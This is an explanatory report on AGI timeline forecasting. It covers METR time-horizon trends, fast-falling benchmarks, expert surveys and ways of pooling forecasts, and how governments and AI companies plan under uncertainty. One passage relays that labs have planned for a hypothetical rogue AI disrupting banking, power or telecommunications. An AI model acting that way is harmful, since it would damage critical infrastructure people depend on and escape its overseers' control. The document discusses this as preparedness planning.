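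In spring 2026 the same institute asked its panel to forecast the best 80% time horizon on METR's chart at the end of the year (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The best horizon was already 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so the panel was in effect predicting that one of the fastest trends in AI was about to stop. If the horizon doubled every 4 months, it would reach 3.4 hours in about 16 days and pass 11 hours by the end of December.

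Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. Heads of AI companies expected progress to be a little faster than it was. He suggests that reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked well.

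Forecasters on Metaculus have moved the other way. Sarma and colleagues note that the site's forecasts for AGI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. But the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028, only about two years away. A median can move later simply because another year has passed without the event, so this change doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress fell short of expectations.

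### Which forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions, so its results may not show how optimistic forecasters are in general. Of the five predictions settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

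People repeat startling predictions, and those about technology tend to have early dates. AI Impacts guessed that this makes recorded public statements up to a decade more optimistic than surveys. The track record also depends on how people count misses. If a company head says six months and the event takes twelve, the ledger lists the prediction as a failure, while Todd would call it a small error.

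People can even disagree about whether a forecast came true. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The ledger lists this as a miss. That October, he said it was true inside Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Critics replied that his original forecast was about code in general.

People who warn against dismissing new technologies have favourite examples too, such as Wilbur Wright's pessimism about powered flight. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects that they rely on a handful of cases from the history of technology. A reader answered that even one example tells you a lot when you start out knowing almost nothing. That is true of an example picked at random, but these examples are a biased sample, because people rarely retell stories of experts who correctly said a technology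 was far off.

A full list of graded predictions is better evidence than a collection of anecdotes. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded all 69 of the one-year predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The forecasters still chose what to predict, and the 48% hit rate means little without the probability they gave each prediction, since it would be excellent for long shots and terrible for near-certainties. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks enough resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated anyone is.

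### Tests that fell quickly

In spring 2025, people who doubted that AGI would arrive soon often pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Ordinary people could solve them, but most language models scored 0% and the best reasoning models scored under 5%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77%.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It puts the AI in small interactive games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. The best AI scored about 0.5% at release, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model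 has available as it works. Only the first score can be fairly compared with those of other companies' models. The second suggests that some of what looked like missing ability was difficulty keeping track of information, which engineers could fix outside the model.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems written for Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem no AI had solved. These scores aren't strictly comparable, since the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, but they can't explain the whole rise in scores.

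| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% | 77% | under a year |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% | 62.7% | under 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |

Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often saturate within two years of release: the best models score so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Tests of abstract puzzles and research-level mathematics took less time than that, so anyone who named either as an obstacle that would take AI decades was wrong.

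In the sceptics' defence, the tests were never presented as measures of AGI. Their designers look for things that current models do badly but might soon do well, so a low score just after release is weak evidence of a deep barrier, and a high score a year later is weak evidence that one has gone. The 0% scores of 2025 therefore supported the sceptics less strongly than they thought.

### Work that stayed hard

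AI improved faster in some areas than in others. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses predictions its author made in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by then, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She checked the predictions in mid-August, with considerable help from AI models.

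AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast. Several AI systems got a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on the sort of problem that no model had solved the year before. AI had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, though it was unclear whether it could write up the results well enough for a top journal. But she knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for 100 guests without help, and even a child's birthday party was doubtful. Lack of demand can't be the reason, because couples would pay for an AI wedding planner. She suspected that the cause was poor reliability and judgement.

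Overall, she thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Ramez Naam similarly argues that benchmarks in general leave out much of the mess of real work, because testers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

Original research is the most important gap for timelines. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In June 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* left that prediction open, judging that AI agents were strong at coding but had not yet shown they could carry out whole research projects on their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published the next month, Kirgis and colleagues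 (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

AI agents usually still need human help with long tasks. Help Net Security, a news site, reported in September 2026 that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. METR's horizon is based on tasks that a model finishes alone, so these agents were less independent than a long horizon might suggest.

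The inability to learn on the job is probably the most discussed of the named obstacles. A new employee improves over months of corrections, but a language model mostly stays the same unless somebody trains it again. In October 2025 Karpathy listed this among the reasons useful agents would take about a decade. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, quotes his summary of the bottleneck: "Actually making it work." In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said that current systems lacked continual learning. In September 2026 Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He objects to the whole approach, so better memory would not resolve his objection.

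Video games offer some evidence on learning, because a player has to improve while playing. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over months. In June the newer Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Agents did much worse at Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game that their training data probably covered less. Even with software built for the game, they won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. AI seems to be getting better at learning within a single long task, but these games don't show that it can learn a job over a year.

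### When does a remaining gap delay arrival?

When AI solves a test, forecasters learn roughly how long one obstacle lasted, but not how many are left. If ten obstacles must be overcome one after another, at an average of three years each, the chance of AGI within ten years is 0.2%. If a forecaster concludes from how quickly obstacles were overcome in 2025 and 2026 that each will take an average of one year, the chance rises to 54%. But if there are 30 obstacles, the chance is less than one in a million even at the faster pace.

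She should also hesitate to apply the faster pace to obstacles nobody has tested. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answers, so obstacles that nobody can write a test for may last longer.

Critics can almost always find something AI still does badly, but that weakness doesn't necessarily delay the milestone being forecast. An AI that plans weddings badly can't do every job better than people, but it could still be an automated coder. Poor judgement about research matters less for an automated coder than for a superhuman AI researcher, which can't exist without good judgement.

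It is harder to judge how much AI's inability to learn on the job will delay progress. A company might replace its programmers with AI that doesn't permanently learn from its work, as long as the AI can read its own notes and the company retrains it every few months. The same workaround might fail in a laboratory where the useful knowledge is in people's heads and changes every week. The obstacle Karpathy named could therefore delay AGI by ten years but hardly delay the automated coder.

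## How is disagreement among experts measured and combined?

Andrej Karpathy thinks useful AI agents are about a decade away, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to outdo human AI researchers during 2027. Someone who can't judge which is right may want to know what experts as a group believe. A survey's result depends on who replies, how the question is worded and how the pollster combines the replies.

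### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In 2022, Grace and colleagues invited researchers from two conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023, they expanded to six venues, and 2,778 took part. In both surveys, they asked about high-level machine intelligence (every task) and full automation of labour (every occupation).

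| Survey taken in | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts published the 2024 survey only in September 2026, when the answers were almost two years old. They also predate METR's first chart of time horizons, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from.

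The large shift between 2022 and 2023 doesn't seem to come from the wider sample, since respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as everybody else. ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, and researchers had seen a year of rapid progress.

The 48-year change in the labour date and the 13-year change for machine intelligence may reflect a similar change in experts' opinions. In the 2023 survey, the chance of full automation rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, about half a percentage point a year. The chance of high-level machine intelligence rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or 2 points a year. At those average rates, both shifts amount to roughly 25 percentage points. When the probability rises slowly over time, a modest change in it can move the 50% date by decades.

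Researchers changed their forecasts much less for particular milestones. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The average date moved only one year earlier, and eleven of the dates moved later. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the shift was also proportionally smaller than for machine intelligence.

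The 2023 survey also contained a small fixed-timeline model. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extended that pace. If a respondent had seen a third of the distance covered in 10 years, the model would predict another 20. The median result was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about machine intelligence, but far from the 93 years they gave for full automation of labour. An unknown obstacle could cause the same error in both methods, because a researcher who hasn't noticed it will overestimate the share of the distance covered.

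People who care about AGI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the topic in the invitation, and they found no sign of a large bias. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it also means most answers were fairly quick judgements by people who study something else.

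Older surveys had more obvious problems. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most professions by around 2040 to 2050. Fisher and Severini point out in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run.

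### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name years put the 50% point for machine intelligence in 2040, while those asked to name probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both versions of the question.

Sarma and colleagues estimate that wording can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, and this gap is slightly larger. Nobody has established why, but the questions suggest two possible causes. Asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it will, which may encourage people to imagine AI arriving. Asking for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years lets respondents give low numbers throughout, and the 50-year option may make 20 years seem soon. People with a firm distribution already in mind would answer both versions consistently, but most respondents probably made up their numbers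 on the spot, so small cues could have a large effect.

The trend between surveys is more reliable than any single date, because Grace and colleagues used both versions of the question each time. Even the group with the later forecast in 2023 expected machine intelligence in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined sample in 2022.

Wording can have a much greater effect on estimates of rare events. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Showing them examples of very unlikely events lowered their answers by nearly six orders of magnitude.

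### A panel that forecasts its own agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters every month. In April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen, assuming it does.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

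The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be a mistake to report this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, because that year is the median only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall 50% point falls in about 2057. (This is approximate, since the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.)

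The panel's date is also surprisingly late compared with the 2042 date from the survey of researchers. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and may cost more than people, while the survey's high-level machine intelligence has to do every task more cheaply than people. So the panel gave a later date for an easier target. The two groups must differ in more than their definitions, although waiting for a majority to agree might add a few years.

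Asking when people will agree avoids the need for an outside judge, but the question is easy to misread. Somebody who expects AGI in 2035, but expects her colleagues to acknowledge it only in 2038, should answer 2038. Expecting 30% of a panel to say that progress was rapid is also different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after an online critic found an error involving this kind of question, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

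### What the experts disagree about

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They trace these differences to disputes about capability, how quickly AI spreads through the economy and how fast it improves after reaching human level.

The capability dispute is about whether today's methods can reach AGI with more computation and data. Supporters say that performance has improved predictably with computation over several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for this to stop at any particular point. Critics say that current systems lack something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect. The strongest criticism is that these systems also can't invent the methods that would replace them. If so, automating today's research won't remove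 the main obstacle, and AI won't help to fix its own flaws in the way Abram Demski hopes.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI needs a fundamental discovery. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% thought it did, while 22% thought AGI already existed. To help answer the question, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost more than $10 billion to train do well on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

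The second dispute, about the economy, often makes people sound further apart on AGI than they are. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but only a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs within the following ten years. The same forecast could sound optimistic to an economist and sceptical to an investor. One piece of evidence for slow adoption is a METR trial, cited by Sarma and colleagues, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

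The third dispute is whether AI that automates research could produce years of progress in months, or whether shortages of hardware, data or ideas would limit the speedup. The answer mostly matters for what happens after AGI, but it can also affect when AGI arrives, because AI may speed up research before it can do all of it.

The capability dispute therefore matters most for the date on which AGI first exists, because it can separate two forecasts by more than 20 years. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that current methods are enough with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. People who expect to need targeted improvements tend to choose the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who expect to need a new approach choose the 2050s or later.

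Fisher and Severini think that the debate depends less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology develops over time. They discuss a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who believes that successive S-curves add up to exponential progress, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who believes that overall progress is itself an S-curve and that we are somewhere in the middle. An exponential and the first half of an S-curve look much alike, so it is hard to settle the matter with past data. Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

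Fisher and Severini reduce the question to whether bottlenecks or innovations grow faster. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks do, stays steady if innovations keep up, and accelerates if innovations outpace the bottlenecks. A forecaster who extends METR's trend assumes that innovations will at least keep up. She can cite the past as evidence, but someone who thinks the easy discoveries are running out can interpret it differently.

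This explains well why the argument lasts, but it understates the role of evidence. If the researchers' dates came mainly from a philosophy of history, the release of ChatGPT and a year of progress should hardly have moved them by 13 years. Fisher and Severini were also mostly discussing whether AGI would transform society, a question that leaves more room for historical judgement than whether a system can do a list of jobs. They wrote in January 2025, before METR's chart gave both sides something to measure.

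### When experts debate

Few people changed their minds about extinction risks during the long debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which suggests that their disagreement did not come mainly from not having heard the other side's arguments. According to Grace and colleagues, superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% at the end of the tournament, and AI experts' was 3%.

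In 2024 the institute published a more intensive study of 22 people, some sceptical about the danger from AI and others concerned about it. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons at length and looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found could be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

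The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered a broader range of harms, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the dispute seems to have been about how soon powerful AI would have such effects.

Experts in a group debate can also agree for bad reasons, such as deference to a famous colleague. The **Delphi method** is meant to prevent this by having experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that took 272 experts through three such rounds. When they named their top three concerns about AI, no concern appeared on more than 27% of the lists. The study covered risks rather than arrival dates,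 but it shows that experts can still disagree after exchanging reasons.

### Combining several probabilities

Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50%, 20% and 5%. The simplest way to combine, or *pool*, these estimates is to average them, which gives 25%.

Another way is to average their *log-odds*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the three forecasts become odds of 1, 1/4 and 1/19. Averaging the logarithms of these odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the cube root:

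pooled odds = (1 × 1/4 × 1/19)^(1/3) = 0.236

Dividing 0.236 by 1.236 turns the odds back into a probability of 19%.

The log-odds method gives more weight to very confident experts. If the third expert said 0.1% instead of 5%, the ordinary average would fall only from 25% to 23%, but the log-odds result would fall from 19% to 6%. If any expert said 0%, the log-odds result would be zero, whatever the others thought.

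Averaging probabilities is appropriate if one of the experts has the right model but nobody knows which. If each has a one-in-three chance of being right, the chance of AGI by 2035 is exactly 25%. Averaging log-odds is better if all three use roughly the same approach and their log-odds differ from the right answer only by random errors, which tend to cancel out. Experts who disagree about whether today's methods are enough are closer to the first case, so 25% seems the better summary. Grace and colleagues also averaged probabilities, year by year, to produce their pooled curves.

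Neither method can give a result outside the range of the individual forecasts, although such a result is sometimes justified when the experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts both start by giving AGI a 10% chance by 2035. Each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises her estimate to 30%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 27/7, or nearly four, so together they raise the odds from 1/9 to about 1.65, a probability of 62%. If both experts saw the same piece of evidence, the combined estimate is still 30%.

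Shared evidence also limits what a large survey can tell us. Suppose n experts are about equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r. Their average is then only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. If r is 0.2, a hundred experts are worth 4.8 independent ones, and the 1,714 people who answered the machine-intelligence question in 2023 are worth 5.0. Adding more people could never bring the total above five. The 0.2 is invented, but AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same models improve, so some correlation is certain. Grace and colleagues themselves caution that the narrower margin of error around their 2023 curve shows only that they know the average opinion more precisely. Individual researchers still disagreed as widely as before.

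A pooled curve can also describe a future that nobody expects. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2070. Averaging their median dates gives 2045, a year that both rule out. Averaging their probabilities represents their views better, because it gives a curve with two humps and nothing in between. But even this curve can mislead if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, because the first forecaster was then wrong and the pooled forecast should become the second forecaster's. Someone who kept only a smoothed version of the curve, without the two forecasts behind it, couldn't make that correction.

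### Should disagreement make a forecast broader?

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over AI timelines. Many intelligent and informed people, often from different fields, have studied the question and still disagree. To hold a narrow forecast, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of them understands the question better than you do. But Ord says that when genuine peers disagree, the other person is right about half the time.

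Ord says that many of the experts, including Kokotajlo, are less certain than their reputations suggest. In a 2023 collection of leading forecasts, every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He also thinks it is reasonable to average the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 for the automation of remote work.

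The argument works even if the experts aren't equals. Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval for the arrival of AGI is 2027 to 2032, and a colleague expects it after 2045. If she gives his view more than a 10% chance of being right, the late end of her interval has to move beyond 2045, even if she is almost nine times as confident in her own view as in his.

Nobody's track record seems to justify odds of nine to one, although a difference in track record could in principle do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose forecast for METR's chart in 2026 was already too low, also thought that AI would not reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours until 2030. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when their survey opened in April 2026, so with a 4-month doubling time AI would reach 8 hours in early 2027. This is a good reason to trust them less on software tasks but a weaker reason to dismiss their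 AGI dates, since an expert can underestimate progress on METR's tasks and still be right that AGI needs something else. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, people who expected AGI before 2030 were no better than anybody else at predicting 2025's results.

Copied opinions make it harder to know how much weight each view deserves. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving after 2045 or never, partly to leave room for the sceptics who see AI as a normal technology. Averaging his forecast with theirs therefore counts the sceptics' view twice. Views can spread among optimists in the same way, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. But copying usually makes people agree more, so any disagreement that remains is quite good evidence that the question is still open.

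The disagreement has also narrowed. Ord recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, which is now what many people with "long" timelines expect. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast for remote work has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. If the disagreement kept narrowing, Ord's argument would support a narrower distribution than his own. The debate studies are a reason to doubt that discussion alone will narrow it further.

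Even if Ord's argument is right, the curve it produces can be misread. A pooled 20% chance within five years could mean that every expert is doubtful, or that one in five is certain and the rest think it impossible. In the second case, a single discovery about whether current methods are enough could move the pooled figure to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. An average hides the models of progress behind the forecasts, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that people learn what those models are.

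Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to unknown obstacles. A pooled forecast widens to account for an obstacle only if at least some of the experts suspect it. If they have all overlooked the same obstacle, their dates may agree closely and still be much too early.

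## How do governments and laboratories plan when experts disagree about timing?

A finance ministry has to write next year's budget, and an AI company has to decide how to guard its next model, even if experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Most published advice is to rely on dates as little as possible. All of the methods still require some forecasting, but several need only a much rougher forecast than an arrival date.

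### RAND's advice

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues tell planners to use forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, because it is plausible and would do great damage. Sarma and colleagues want government agencies to prepare in the same way for AGI arriving early. They think it makes little practical difference whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2030, and they trust the growth of computing power and investment more than any specific date.

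Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did most of the drafting of RAND's review, while RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The researchers missed at least one error. The review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' forecasts looked just like everybody else's, years after Armstrong and Sotala had accepted that the finding was a mistake.

Some researchers doubt that "when will AGI arrive?" is a sensible question, because AI's abilities are so uneven. A system that outdoes people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain. Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI is a coherent target if it means doing every task as well as a human expert. They take more seriously the possibility that the field is what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers don't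 yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data may not settle the argument. Either way, planners can track several abilities separately without assuming that AGI will arrive at a single moment.

People who want to prepare for early arrival often argue that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too soon, as in the invented example where preparing paid off above a 7% chance. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any precaution. Acting too early has costs that are easy to overlook, such as rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, or limits on AI tools that defend against attacks. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. They recommend starting with measures that are useful whatever the date, such as hiring government staff who can evaluate AI systems. For other policies, they suggest different signals to act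 on:

| Policy | When to act | How timing still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI shows a dangerous ability, even before release | Planners should assume the shorter plausible timelines |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously | Projects take years and may come too late |
| Help for displaced workers | When job losses or falling wages appear | Lawmakers need years to set up the programmes |

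Continuous government support for AI research might speed up AI, even though the policy is meant to suit any timeline. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic forecasts may have the same effect because they attract money and talent. They also concede that much of the preparation they recommend will not be ready in time if the company heads who expect AGI within one to four years are right.

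### Scenarios for 2030

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives no date for AGI, although its writers had advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. To show how widely the future could vary, the report uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which considers all four plausible.

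| Progress | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does some hours-long tasks quickly, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant that can't reliably learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after its golden era |
| Continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer and learns on the job to some extent | Moore's law |
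| Accelerates | Matches or outdoes people at cognitive work and learns easily as it goes | The fall in the cost of DNA sequencing |

In the first two scenarios, obstacles slow AI progress. A ministry can plan for progress to stall without knowing which obstacles would cause it.

The scenarios have also held up better than the trend Bengio and colleagues published with them. In February 2026, the group projected that if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, AI might complete tasks of several hours by 2027, at an 80% success rate. By May 2026, the best 80% time horizon on METR's chart had passed three hours.

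The four scenarios come without probabilities, so a minister can prepare for whichever is most convenient. Bengio and colleagues give odds on a related question. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years' worth of recent progress would soon happen in two years, and superforecasters gave 8%. Anybody deciding how much to spend on preparing for the fourth scenario needs at least a rough probability like these.

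RAND's "Day After" games avoid the question of timing by starting after a crisis has begun. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. For RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, former officials, business leaders and others played 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. The games usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. RAND recommends that lawmakers approve emergency spending in advance that would start once job losses pass a set level.

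RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven other games in which players acted as American policymakers facing a Chinese influence campaign. The campaign exploited anger about AI and led to physical attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond.

RAND paid for these games itself, and two hours of play can't show how a real crisis would go. The games are more useful for finding slow procedures, because fixing those lets a government respond with less warning. They give no reason to prepare for an AI crisis before a pandemic or a war, since that choice again requires some idea of how likely each one is.

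AI companies hold similar exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have planned for a rogue AI that disrupts banking, power or telecommunications. OpenAI said it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable.

### Thresholds instead of dates

Sarma and colleagues also recommend *reassessment triggers*, observable events that should make planners revise their assumptions. Two examples are AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to rethink plans that assume a late arrival.

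It can be hard to tell whether a trigger has occurred. Redwood Research estimates that an AI with a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tests has a horizon of about six working weeks on easily checked software tasks, but as little as 4 hours on AI companies' own work. Depending on which tasks count, the first trigger has either already occurred or is about five doublings of the time horizon away. AI companies hold most of the data needed to assess the second trigger. Even an accurate figure could mislead, because companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace.

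Sarma and colleagues also doubt that triggers should set off responses automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. They would use a trigger to start a review. An automatic response makes more sense for RAND's emergency spending, because job losses are the harm that the spending is meant to relieve.

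In their *frontier safety frameworks*, AI companies promise stronger security or tighter limits on use once tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), though many of the measures are voluntary and companies have not consistently kept earlier voluntary promises.

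These duties don't depend on a date, so if an unknown obstacle delays a dangerous capability by ten years, the company's duty starts ten years later. But the thresholds cover only dangers already identified and defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an older version of Anthropic's policy, since rewritten, which set aside a group of worrying capabilities for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present".

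Regulators often use computing power as a rough measure of a model's ability. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but the threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If developers need only a third as much computation each year for the same result, a rate that Bengio and colleagues cite, then in about two years a model trained with a tenth of the threshold will match one trained at the threshold today.

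Timing matters most for safeguards, because they take time to build. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers at Google DeepMind can use forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold to plan their safeguards. This requires a forecast of the next dangerous ability, but not a date for AGI.

Suppose a company needs its safeguards ready when AI reaches a time horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and starts building them when AI reaches some shorter trigger horizon. The company can calculate its warning time with the formula that turns a time horizon into an arrival date, using the trigger horizon in place of the present one.

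| Doubling time | Warning if work starts at 120 hours (three weeks) | Where to start for two years' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 8 hours |
| 4 months | 16 months | 31 hours |
| 7 months | 28 months | 186 hours |

If the safeguards take two years to build, a company that starts building them at 120 hours will be late at either of the faster paces. With a 3-month doubling time, it would need to start at 8 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had passed by February 2026.

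The company therefore needs to know roughly how fast AI is improving, even if it never forecasts when AGI will arrive. An unknown obstacle would give it more time, though it would have prepared safeguards earlier than necessary. An unexpected acceleration is more dangerous because safeguards can fall behind. Safeguards that had fallen behind led to OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, when the company had to stop to strengthen them.

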